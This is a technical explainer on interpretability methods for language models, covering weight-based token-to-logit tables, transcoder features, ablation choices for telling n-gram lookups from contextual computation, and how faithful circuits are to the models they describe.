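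## Reading the token-to-logit table from the weights

A researcher can look for a stored lookup table without running any prompts, by multiplying the weights along one route from a token to the logits and checking which next tokens score highest in the result. This adds to an n-gram baseline, which can show that a circuit's predictions match a lookup on the tested prompts but not whether the model stores that lookup anywhere.

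### Three products of weights

The direct path, W_U W_E, is the simplest of these products. Its entry for current token a and next token b is w_b · e_a, where e_a is the embedding of a and w_b is b's row of W_U. In a model with no layers, this matrix can at best represent the log bigram probabilities.

The other two products describe a single transcoder feature. Besides its decoder vector d, the feature has an encoder vector p, which determines how strongly it activates. For each token in the vocabulary, a researcher can compute

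de-embedding score of token a = p · e_a

direct logit attribution of token b = w_b · d.

The de-embedding score measures how much a token's embedding contributes directly to the feature's activation. Dunefsky and colleagues sort the whole vocabulary by this score. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably fires on the endings of certain European surnames. Direct logit attribution measures how much each unit of the feature's activation adds directly to the logit of b.

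The feature's nonlinearity connects the two. If the MLP layer receives only the embedding of a, the features together add

T(b, a) = Σ max(0, p_i · e_a + β_i) (w_b · d_i), summed over all features i,

to the logit of b, where β_i is the encoder's constant term for feature i. The current token determines everything on the right-hand side, so T is a table from tokens to next-token scores, like the direct path. Here is what one feature with β = −2 might add to it, if its direct logit attribution is 0.8 for "Obama" and 0.3 for "Hussein" (all the numbers are invented).

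| Current token | De-embedding score | Activation | Added to "Obama" | Added to "Hussein" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | 6 | 4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Michelle | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| table | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In such a model, the direct path could have an entry of −0.5 for "Obama" after "Barack". A researcher who looked only at W_U W_E would think the model had no such association, although the two routes together add 2.7 to the logit. In models that use the same matrix to embed and unembed, the direct path is also symmetric, so it has the same entry for "Obama" after "Barack" as for "Barack" after "Obama". The feature can promote the first without promoting the second because its encoder and decoder are different vectors.

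This calculation makes sense for a transcoder because its features stand in for the MLP layer's computation. An SAE only reconstructs its input. If it reconstructed e_a perfectly, its decoder vectors, weighted by their activations, would add up to e_a, and multiplying by W_U would give the direct path again. The de-embedding score and direct logit attribution are still useful descriptions of an SAE feature, but chaining them doesn't give a new token-to-logit table.

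Finding an entry in the table also doesn't show that a prediction depends on it. To check, the researcher can compare the table with the circuit's output on a real prompt, using the difference between two logits. In the example, the feature favours "Obama" over "Hussein" by 2.0 after "Barack". If the circuit's total margin on the prompt is 2.5, this entry supplies 80 per cent of it, but if the margin is 12, most of it comes from elsewhere.

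Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much a researcher can learn this way without seeing the text. They picked a random feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what it detected using only weights, activations and token positions. On one prompt, the feature fired at token 37. Some of its input came from first-layer features at the same position whose top de-embedding token was a semicolon. More came through attention from earlier positions, where the de-embeddings pointed to a year at token 36, a surname at token 35 and an opening bracket at token 31. The researchers guessed that the feature fires on semicolons inside academic citations, and the examples that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

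This case was chosen for the main text, so it may be a favourable one. It still shows how the method can reveal that a feature isn't a lookup. The table for the current token explains why the feature fires on a semicolon, but the bracket, surname and year distinguish a citation from other lists.

### What an attention head adds

A researcher can also write out the table inside an attention head. If the head attends to an earlier token c with weight A, it adds

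A × (w_b · W_OV e_c)

to the logit of b, ignoring the layers in between. W_OV is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies from a position and how it writes the result. The product W_U W_OV W_E therefore has a row for each next token and a column for each attended token. A separate product, e_a · W_QK e_c, scores how strongly the current token a attends to c, and softmax turns these scores into attention weights.

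Elhage and colleagues could read skip-trigrams directly from the weights of their one-layer, attention-only models by taking the two products together. If "Israel" occurred earlier and the current token is "K", one skip-trigram promotes "nes", as in "Knesset". Others complete names that the tokenizer splits. "Ralph" is one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. If " Ralph" occurred earlier and the current token is "R", a head can promote "alph".

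Whether such a table counts as an n-gram lookup depends on how far back the head attends. A head that always attends one position back gives a trigram lookup. A head that attends to the current position just adds to the bigram table, which may partly explain why Chang and Bergen found attention parameters in their bigram subnetworks. If a head can attend to "Israel" from any distance, the table is not an n-gram lookup for any small n.

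Most heads in these models copy, meaning they raise the logit of the token they attend to. By one measure, based on positive eigenvalues in a head's table, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. Elhage and colleagues caution that this measure doesn't prove a head copies, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

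A copying head's output table mostly maps each token to itself, so it contains little information about which token follows which. But Elhage and colleagues found that these heads mainly attend to tokens that could plausibly come next. Some bigram-like knowledge is therefore in the attention scores, and a researcher who reads only the token-to-logit tables would miss it.

Splitting a skip-trigram between two tables also produces a characteristic error. The current token affects how much the head attends to "keep", but not which continuations the head then promotes. If one head promotes "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", it must also promote "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Researchers can test this prediction from the weights by checking whether a circuit that relies on the head raises the logit of "bay" after "keep … in", as it should unless another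 part of the model cancels the effect.

Skip-trigrams don't completely describe even a one-layer model, because a head's attention to one token depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose "keep" has an attention score of 4 and 20 other tokens have scores of 0. Softmax gives "keep" a weight of 0.73. If one more token appears with a score of 6, the weight on "keep" falls to 0.11 and its effect on "mind" shrinks, even though no entry in either table has changed. A list of skip-trigrams therefore shows what a head can do when it attends to a token, but not how large the effect will be in a particular text.

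In larger models, a head often feeds a feature instead of the logits. The same method works, and the de-embedding score through the head, p · W_OV e_c, measures how much token c would activate the feature if the head attended to it. Dunefsky and colleagues use such scores to trace circuits, with the attention weights taken from the prompt.

### Normalisation and the first MLP layer

The formulas so far leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer and before W_U. In GPT-2, it subtracts the vector's mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by learned gains and adds learned constants. Elhage and colleagues note that a researcher can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weight matrices. The divisor depends on the whole vector, including whatever attention has added from earlier tokens.

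This rescaling matters little for a single feature's direct logit attribution, since dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which tokens the feature favours. It matters more at the encoder, because the constant β isn't rescaled. If the scale in the "Barack" example were half as large, the de-embedding score would fall from 6 to 3 and the activation from 4 to 1. For "Michelle", the score would be 1.5 and the feature wouldn't fire. Context can therefore switch entries in a per-token table on or off just by changing the length of the vector.

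Dunefsky and colleagues treat the scale as a constant, which they estimate by comparing the vector's length before and after normalisation. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead normalise each decoder vector alone, as if nothing else were in the residual stream. When they checked the effect on attention scores in Gemma-2-9B, features ranked similarly with and without this step, with average rank correlations from 0.88 to 0.99. Neither ranking uses the scale from a real text, so the check doesn't show how accurate the approximation is in context. A simple precaution is to compute the table at a low and a high scale that both occur in ordinary text and trust only the entries that hold at both.

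The first MLP layer causes a different problem, because later layers may depend more on its output than on the raw embedding. Dunefsky and colleagues observe that transcoder features for this layer in GPT-2 small tend to be single-token features. Knowing which of these features were active would have let them reconstruct much of a hidden prompt, so they excluded that information from a stricter version of their blind tests.

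The layer therefore acts partly as an extension of the embedding, giving each token the vector e_a + m_a, where m_a is the first MLP layer's output for that token. A later feature might have p · e_a = 0.2 and p · m_a = 5 for "Barack". Its ordinary de-embedding score of 0.2 would make it look almost unrelated to "Barack", but its score from the extended embedding is 5.2.

This extension is exact in some architectures and approximate in others. In the Pythia models, the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel on the same input, so the first MLP layer receives only the current token's embedding and m_a is the same in every text. In GPT-2, the first MLP layer runs after the first attention layer and also receives information about the token's position, so m_a is an approximation. A researcher might estimate it by running each token alone or averaging over many texts.

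### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with two digits that make the second year later than the first. Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behaviour to a circuit in which the layer 10 MLP (MLP10) plays an important part. Dunefsky and colleagues later studied the same behaviour with transcoders, using all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", where YY is any two digits.

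They looked for the MLP10 features whose activations varied most across the prompts. On individual prompts, these features received their strongest input from first-layer features for two-digit numbers, through head 1 of layer 9. That alone would be weak evidence, since every prompt contains a two-digit number. But the fixed connections, which don't depend on any prompt, gave a similar result. For a first-layer feature with decoder vector d and an MLP10 feature with encoder vector p, the fixed connection through the head is

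p · W_OV d.

The first-layer features with the strongest connections also had two-digit numbers among their top de-embedding tokens. There are only 100 two-digit tokens in a vocabulary of more than 50,000, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

They then computed each MLP10 feature's direct logit attribution for every possible ending. For each of the three features with the highest variance, the years that activated it most came just before the years it promoted, and it lowered the logits of earlier years. A small set of such features, each covering a range of years, could approximate "greater than" without storing 100 separate rows.

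The year scores in this analysis are computed along the path through the first MLP layer and head 1 of layer 9. A plain de-embedding, which multiplies MLP10's encoder vectors by the raw embedding, would leave out both steps.

No bigram lookup can produce the behaviour, because the last token is "17" in every prompt and the right answer depends on the earlier year. But the MLP step is close to a lookup. The head brings information about YY to the last position, and the features turn it into scores for the next token. This is a stored table indexed by an attended token, as in a skip-trigram.

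The prompts don't rule out every short lookup, though. GPT-2 splits "1737" into "17" and "37", so the last three tokens of the prompt are "37", "to" and "17". A 4-gram table with one row for each YY could give the right answers. Prompts such as "The war that began in 1737 finally ended in 17" would put the first year further back and also test whether the head still finds it.

The usual score for this task is the total probability of later endings minus the total probability of all other two-digit endings, averaged over the prompts. A bigram lookup that always predicted "99" would be right on 99 of the 100 prompts and score 0.98 out of 1, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit uses the first year. The better evidence is that the features' activations change with YY and that different features promote different ranges of endings.

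Dunefsky and colleagues used this score to compare transcoder features with MLP10's original neurons. They ranked the 100 features and 100 neurons that varied most, kept the top k of each, and set the rest to zero. The features did better than the neurons when fewer than 24 units were kept. It took many more neurons to match the performance of a handful of features, which recovered most of the original model's performance, though even the full transcoder didn't match the original model.

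Performance dropped sharply at the 24th feature. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest this might be because the feature raised the logits of all the two-digit endings about equally. They also plotted the results without this feature.

A uniform boost can't fully explain the drop, though. Adding the same amount to every two-digit logit leaves their relative probabilities unchanged and raises their total probability, so a positive score should rise. The feature may instead affect the last layer, or lengthen the vector so that normalisation shrinks the other features' contributions. Its direct logit attribution alone can't distinguish these possibilities. The curve without the feature also slightly favours transcoders, because the decision to remove the feature came after the drop was visible.

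### How many features write readable tokens

The greater-than analysis covers a few features in one layer. Liu and Deng applied similar products to whole SAE dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they multiplied the encoder vector by the embedding matrix and the decoder vector by the unembedding matrix. They then used three measures to decide whether the top tokens on either side formed a coherent group:

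- the average similarity in spelling among the top ten tokens
- the average cosine similarity among those tokens' embeddings
- the entropy of the scores over the top 100 tokens, which is low when a few tokens dominate.

A feature counts as "semantic" if it passes a threshold on all three. The output-side thresholds are the median values in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. On average across layers, 24.0 per cent of features passed in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. These shares depend heavily on the thresholds.

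| Strictness of the thresholds | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| 50th percentile (adopted) | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 75th percentile | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The pattern across layers is more stable. In the Gemma models, which use the same matrix to embed and unembed, the share is high in the early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices. Its input-side share starts high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model, while its output-side share rises from almost zero to more than 50 per cent in the last layer. A bigram entry in Llama may therefore need at least two features, an early one that recognises the current token and a later one that promotes the next. A search for single features with readable tokens on both sides would miss such an entry.

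These percentages don't estimate how many features are bigram entries. A feature that fires on "New" and promotes "York", "Zealand" and "Jersey" would be an excellent example of a bigram entry, but it could fail the spelling test. A feature that promotes "your", "Your" and "yours" would probably pass, but it might only preserve the identity of a "your" already in the input. This is a real possibility in Gemma-2-9B, where the average cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors is about 0.8 in most layers, so many features read and write similar directions. To identify a bigram entry, a researcher has to check that the tokens the feature promotes tend to follow the tokens it fires on.

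Liu and Deng also tested whether the output-side scores predict what features do in the running model. They deleted up to 100 passing features in each of 16 layers, eight in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B, each on the prompt that activated it most. The logit of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Deleting a comparison feature that failed all three tests changed the same logit by 0.02 to 0.13.

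The comparison exaggerates the difference. The features in each pair had decoder vectors of similar length, but the passing feature was at its strongest on that prompt, while the comparison feature only had to be active. The logit was also for the passing feature's own top token, which there was no reason to expect the comparison feature to affect. The result still supports the narrower conclusion that later layers don't usually cancel the direct effect predicted from the weights.

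Features that fail the tests can still matter to a prediction, because some influence where the next layer attends. Liu and Deng multiplied the decoder vectors by the next layer's attention weights to simulate how each feature would distribute its attention over the others. They found that 54 per cent of features in Gemma-2-9B and 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B gave more than 95 per cent of their attention to ten others in at least one head. Deleting such features changed the real attention pattern far more than deleting comparison features did. A token-to-logit table omits this influence, so a circuit with a convincing bigram table can still depend on context through the attention scores.

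## Ablations that keep the last tokens and change the context

To test directly whether a circuit uses earlier text, researchers can change or remove that text while keeping the last few tokens fixed. They can edit the prompt or use ablation, which means overwriting some of the network's activations while it runs. The choice of ablation matters because several common ones remove the last token's contribution along with the context's.

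### Changing the text before the ending

Suppose a researcher wants to test the claim that a circuit is a trigram lookup, using the prompt "The keys on the cabinet". The last two tokens are local, and everything before them is context. The researcher measures the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", then runs the circuit on many other texts that end in "the cabinet". A trigram lookup would give the same logit difference every time. This resampling removes all information from the earlier text but keeps the last two tokens, and also their positions if the texts are equally long.

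Real texts that end in the right words are better than unrelated paragraphs with the ending pasted on, because the abrupt join may affect the model's output. The researcher should also report the spread of the results, since an average can hide opposite effects when some contexts make "are" more likely and others make "is" more likely.

With an attribution graph, the researcher also has to recalculate the frozen attention patterns for each new text. Otherwise, a head that attended to the second position because "keys" was there will keep attending to it, and the graph will still depend on the original context.

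An ablation can also remove only one kind of information from the context. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021), for instance, deletes every word that isn't a noun from the earlier part of a text, leaves the most recent tokens intact, and measures how much worse the predictions become. The narrowest version changes a single word, such as "keys" to "key". This removes the information that the subject is plural but keeps almost everything else, so any change in the output is easy to explain. If the output doesn't change, the researcher learns only that this one word didn't matter.

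Automated circuit discovery relies on similar swaps, and this affects whether it can find a lookup at all. Li and Subramani used such pairs in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). They matched each prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer. In a logical expression such as "true and (false or true) =", they changed one part so that the truth value flipped. One of their methods builds on a score of the form

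(activation on the corrupted prompt − activation on the original) × (effect on the output per unit of activation).

Both prompts end in "=". If a component at the last position depends only on that token, its activation is the same on both, so its score there is zero. The method would leave it out of the circuit even if it supplied most of the logit. A circuit found from pairs with the same ending therefore can't rule out a lookup for that ending.

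### Blocking attention

Another approach leaves the text unchanged but blocks attention to the earlier context. Setting a head's attention score for a position to minus infinity before softmax makes its attention weight on that position zero.

To limit the model to the last two tokens of "The keys on the cabinet", the researcher has to block attention from both "the" and "cabinet" to all tokens before that pair, in every layer. Restricting only "cabinet" isn't enough, because information about the plural subject could move to the second "the" in one layer and from there to "cabinet" in a later one. Unlike shortening the prompt, blocking attention keeps the final tokens at their original positions.

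An ablation that blocks attention to earlier tokens should leave the beginning-of-text marker visible. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) blocked attention in models doing arithmetic and found that cutting off the marker severely hurt performance. Leaving it visible does not weaken this test, because nothing comes before the marker and its activations are therefore the same in every text.

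Blocking also changes the weights on the tokens that remain. Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the earlier text, 0.3 to the marker and 0.2 to the current token. After blocking, the last two weights become 0.6 and 0.4, because they have to add up to 1. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) avoids this by zeroing the vector that the head would copy from a token, which leaves the weights at 0.3 and 0.2. But those weights still depend on how much attention the earlier text received, so a little contextual information gets through.

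### What to put in place of a feature

To test particular features in a circuit, the researcher overwrites their activations, and the replacement value determines what the test removes. Let a be a feature's activation on the prompt, ā its average over all text, and ā_t its average over occurrences of the current token t. Then

a = ā + (ā_t − ā) + (a − ā_t).

The first term is the feature's mean activation over all tokens, the second is what the current token adds, and the third is what this particular context adds. The "York" feature from the variance example activates at 8 on "York" after "New", 4 on "York" after other words, and 0 on all other tokens. Its mean is 3 overall and 6 on "York", so for "York" in "New York" the three terms are 3, 3 and 2.

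| Replacement | New activation | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | All three terms | Nothing |
| Overall mean | 3 | The token and context terms | The feature's usual level |
| Value from a text with "York" but not "New" | 4 | The difference between the two contexts | The token, and anything else the texts share |
| Mean over occurrences of "York" | 6 | The context term | The token's usual contribution |

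Zero ablation can't separate a lookup from contextual computation, because it removes both. A second feature might have an activation of 8 on "York" in every context. On "New York", zero ablation lowers both features by 8, which has the same effect on the output if their decoder vectors are the same. Token-conditional mean ablation lowers the first feature by 2 and leaves the second unchanged.

Replacing the activation with its overall mean is hardly better for the sparse features in a dictionary. "York" filled half of the positions in the example, far more than it would in ordinary text. If it filled one in a thousand, the overall mean would be 0.006, and replacing the activation with that would be practically the same as setting it to zero.

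To test a whole circuit, the researcher ablates all its features at once and compares how much zero ablation and token-conditional mean ablation each reduce the logit difference. In an invented example, the clean logit difference between the right answer and its main rival is 4.0. Zero ablation reduces it to 0.5, while token-conditional mean ablation reduces it only to 3.6. The features therefore contribute 3.5 in total, of which 0.4, or about 11 per cent, depends on context, so most of what the circuit does on this prompt is a lookup.

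A small share can still decide a close prediction. If the clean difference were 0.3, losing the same 0.4 would make it −0.1 and reverse the answer, so this test needs conflict prompts too.

Averaging the losses can also hide a circuit's dependence on context. The context terms sum to zero over all occurrences of a token, because ā_t is the average of the activations. If the output responds roughly linearly, the average loss over a random sample of those occurrences will be close to zero even for a strongly contextual circuit. The researcher should instead average the absolute values of the changes, or use prompts on which the contextual hypothesis predicts a particular direction.

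For a longer window, the average must be taken over occurrences of the same last n−1 tokens. As with the variance share, there may be few of these, so the average should exclude the prompt being tested.

Replacing several features with their separate averages can also produce a combination that never occurs. Suppose one "bank" feature activates at 10 in texts about rivers and 0 in texts about finance, and another does the reverse. If both kinds of text are equally common, averaging sets both features to 5. Taking all the values from one other occurrence of "bank" avoids this, but the result then depends on the occurrence chosen, so the researcher has to repeat the test with many of them.

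### Which occurrences to average over

The largest test of token-conditional means on a circuit used arithmetic. Mamidanna and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B sums of three numbers. After the first 15 of its 32 layers, they replaced each token's activation with its average over other sums that had the same token in the same place. In the next two layers, they let the last token attend to all the others. After that, it could attend only to itself and the marker. The other tokens had this restriction throughout. The reduced model correctly answered 99.5 per cent of the sums that the full model got right.

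A lookup on the last token could not produce the answers, because that token is the same in every sum and the answer depends on all three numbers. The first step alone could still be mistaken for evidence of a lookup, because for 15 layers the model used activations that contained no information about the other numbers. The context reaches the last token in the next two layers. When Mamidanna and colleagues instead ran the full model and blocked the last token's attention to earlier text in only the first of those two layers, performance dropped sharply on every task they tried. A null result therefore supports the input claim only if the ablation covers every route by which context could reach the output.

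Their averages also came from other sums of the same kind, so they still contained the information that the prompt was a sum of three numbers. This suited their question, because they wanted to remove only the particular numbers. A lookup test should remove that information too, because the last token doesn't determine it. An equals sign is the same token in a sum and in a computer program, and a true bigram lookup would treat both alike. The averages for a lookup test should therefore come from ordinary text.

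A similar problem arises when researchers average by position. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate mean for each prompt position over 20,000 samples. If every prompt follows one template, the last position always holds the same token, so the mean at that position is a token-conditional mean for that template. In ordinary text, a given position could hold any token, so the same procedure would erase the token as well as the context.

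Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ablations in the early layers. They used the activation that each token produces alone after the marker, let each token attend only to itself and the marker, copied the original embeddings, and averaged over random tokens. The model got no answers right under any of them. They attribute this both to the model rarely or never meeting such activations in normal use and to the isolated tokens lacking background information about the structure of the sum. We can't tell from a score of zero which explanation is right. The first would make the failure an artifact of the ablation, while the second would make it a real effect of context, since the structure of the sum comes from the other tokens.

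A token's activation when run in isolation is a poor substitute for its average activation, at least in Qwen-3-14B. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) compared the two at every layer for the 1,000 most common tokens. After the component shared by all tokens was subtracted, the cosine similarity, averaged over layers, was 0.80 in GPT-2 small, 0.69 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.52 in Qwen-3-14B.

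Adler and colleagues also applied averaging to whole models at different points in training. For every attention head in three Pythia models, they replaced the attention weights with weights based on how much one token attends to another on average, and replaced the copied vectors with each token's average. Tokens outside the most common 1,000 kept the model's own computation. Up to about step 100, this made almost no difference to the loss, although the loss had already fallen by more than three nats. From step 128 to the end of training, the gap in loss between the original and averaged models grew. The larger models had lower losses than the smaller ones, but averaging the attention made the losses about equal, so the larger models' advantage came from their use of context.

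The experiment rules out any useful dependence on word order early in training, at least for common tokens. It does not show that the early models were bigram lookups. The averaged heads still receive every token in the prompt and ignore only the order of the tokens and the particular context of each, so the model could still have been using a word from a hundred tokens back.

### Why two ablations can disagree

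A model may have more than one route to the same answer. Chen and colleagues, cited in Rai and colleagues' study of circuit discovery, found that several circuits with few components in common can support the same task. Suppose two heads both carry the information that "keys" is plural, and either is enough. Ablating the contextual features that depend on the first head then changes nothing, so the circuit looks like a lookup.

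Changing the text is a good check against backups, because no component can recover information that is no longer in the prompt. If resampling the context changes the model's output but token-conditional ablation of the circuit doesn't, something outside the circuit is probably using the context. Backups can also hide a lookup. Cho and colleagues measured recovery after deleting token features, which suggests that the rest of the network often still promotes the token.

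Even when a researcher replaces every feature at a layer, contextual information can also remain in the dictionary's error term, the part of the activation that the features failed to reconstruct. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) test for this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They replace an SAE's reconstruction with its average, keep the error term, and compare the damage with that from replacing the whole activation with its average. If replacing only the reconstruction does much less damage, the features have missed something the task needs. The same comparison works with token-conditional averages, where a large difference would mean the error term carries context.

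Researchers have known for some time that such choices affect the apparent quality of a circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six of them:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- what value to insert
- which token positions to change
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
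- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

One paper compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had made the same set of methodological choices. It also found that small changes in method often led to significantly different scores, and concluded that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the ablation.

Miller and colleagues point out that mean ablation and ablation with values from other prompts delete only the information that varies across the chosen set of prompts. If every prompt in the set ends in "cabinet", the ablation leaves the last token's contribution in place, but if the endings vary, it removes that contribution. The same circuit could pass the first test and fail the second, and both results would be correct because the tests measure different things.

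Later comparisons are more reassuring, but less so than they first appear. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablates the 1 per cent of units most responsive to each grammatical pattern and compares how much grammatical accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation. The correlation between the two sets of drops was at least 0.988 in five models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In those five models, the units' average activations were already close to zero, so the two ablations were nearly the same intervention. GPT-2's averages were often far from zero, and the choice of ablation mattered in that model.

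Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with means taken over corrupted prompts. The drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for attention heads and MLP layers, and at 0.80 or 0.86 for individual neurons, depending on how they had found the circuit. This supports their conclusions about those circuits, but it doesn't show how much of the circuits' behavior is a lookup. In the addition task, for example, their means erase the numbers at their own positions as well as the context at the final "=".

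### One circuit for many prompts

Most circuit studies average their scores over a set of prompts and report a single circuit. Two studies from May 2026 tested assumptions behind this practice.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, questioned the assumption that a model handles all examples of a task in the same way. They first mixed tasks that clearly need different mechanisms, including addition and entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and must then say what a particular box contains. They scored circuits for faithfulness on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than a model with everything ablated.

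In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the separate circuits. It scored well on both tasks because it combined two mechanisms. Twenty-eight per cent of its connections were in both separate circuits, 15 per cent were only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent were in neither.

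Rai and colleagues then looked within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing details such as the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. They used 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 to test it. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. One-way transfer is ambiguous because one mechanism may include the other, so the 7 pairs are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. The assumption that a model uses a single mechanism for each task fails in some cases, but the study doesn't show that it usually fails.

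Li and Subramani asked instead whether a circuit is consistent across prompts and specific to its task. They used six tasks and five models of up to 4 billion parameters, with 1,000 prompts per task to find the circuits and 200 to test them. They kept the top 10 per cent of components for each prompt, then defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the prompts. To measure specificity, they compared the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit with the drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

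They ran everything with two scoring methods, and the table gives both results.

| Unit | Median share of a prompt's circuit found in the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% and 78.4% | 0.7 and 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

The large components recur from prompt to prompt, but most of them seem to be ones that every task needs. The neurons are specific to their tasks but vary a lot between prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani also tried SAE features, which were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. This preliminary result from one model suggests that a feature circuit averaged over many prompts may describe few of them well. The two scoring methods also disagreed about which components belong to a task. On average, the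 circuits they found for the same task overlapped less than the circuits one method found for two different tasks.

Neither study tested lookups, but the same averaging can merge a lookup with a contextual computation. For example, a scoring method that can detect both might be run on 100 prompts, where the last token determines the answer on 70 and the model has to use the context on the other 30. A contextual connection that scores 5 on those 30 prompts and 0 on the rest averages 1.5. A lookup connection that scores 1 on every prompt averages 1. If the cutoff is 0.8, both enter the circuit, and the diagram makes it look as if the model always combines them.

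With only 5 contextual prompts, the average for the contextual connection falls to 0.25, and the connection drops out of the circuit. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on every prompt, while the remaining circuit has 4 on the 95 easy prompts and −2 on the 5 contextual ones. The circuit's average is then 3.7, or 92.5 per cent of the full model's, which is excellent by the usual standard even though the circuit gets every contextual prompt wrong. Li and Subramani's rule of keeping what appears in at least half of the prompts would drop the contextual connection in both examples.

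Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts before looking for circuits, and they tried to automate this by clustering prompts with similar scores. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the clusters mostly separated the two variants. Four of these pairs then gave circuits that clearly covered different variants, while random groups showed a boundary between variants in two of the seven. For the other pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

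For lookups, it is better to group the prompts by whether an n-gram baseline already gives the model's answer. Researchers should also report the token-conditional ablation prompt by prompt, because an average loss of 0.4 could mean that context adds 0.4 on every prompt, or that ten prompts in a hundred lose 4.0 and the rest lose nothing.

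## How dictionary training and graph construction can create or hide a lookup

The features in a circuit come from a dictionary trained separately from the model. That training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and a dictionary can achieve both by memorizing common inputs, even where the model does something more general. The circuit can then show a lookup that the model lacks. Standard attribution graphs can also hide a lookup that the model does have, because they leave out one of the main ways that context affects a prediction.

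### The circuit describes a replacement model

An attribution graph explains a replacement model, in which transcoder features substitute for the MLP layers. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the explanation holds for the original model only if the replacement model is faithful to it.

Matching outputs are weak evidence that a graph reflects the model's own computation. The error terms make the outputs match exactly on the prompt that the graph explains, but without them the match can be poor. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), when cross-layer transcoder features completely replace the MLP outputs, the model's top prediction agrees with the original's on only about 50 per cent of prompts from the Pile.

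Other replacement models agree with the original model much more often. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and concludes that transcoder quality can't explain why a certain kind of circuit is missing at that size. Agreement between outputs can't establish this, because a replacement model that looks up answers in a table could give the same outputs as an original that computes them.

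Interventions on the original model are a better check. In one example, researchers suppress a "Texas" feature and add a "California" one, and the original model answers "Sacramento". If the replacement model misrepresented the computation, the effects it predicts would tend not to appear. This check is only partial for lookups. If adding a "Barack" feature's decoder vector to the residual stream raises the logit of "Obama", that shows the direction promotes "Obama", but not that the original model produces the direction by looking up "Barack".

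Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, explains why this problem is more serious for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE describes what the activations contain, so features that are readable and reconstruct the activations well are unlikely to mislead badly. A transcoder replaces a computation, and it can produce the right outputs through a different mechanism that behaves differently on unusual inputs. Each transcoder has to match the real activations after a single nonlinear step, which limits how much the mechanism can differ, but Olah built a small example in which it still does.

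### A feature for a repeated data point

The "model" in Olah's example is the absolute-value function, applied separately to each number in a list. Two simple units per number compute it exactly:

|x_i| = max(0, x_i) + max(0, −x_i).

Each x_i is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds these units without difficulty. Olah then made one particular input much more common than the rest, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), and the transcoder learned a feature that adds

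p × max(0, λ p·x − b)

to the output. It fires on p and writes p. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The absolute-value function has no special response to p, so the transcoder memorised something that the model had not.

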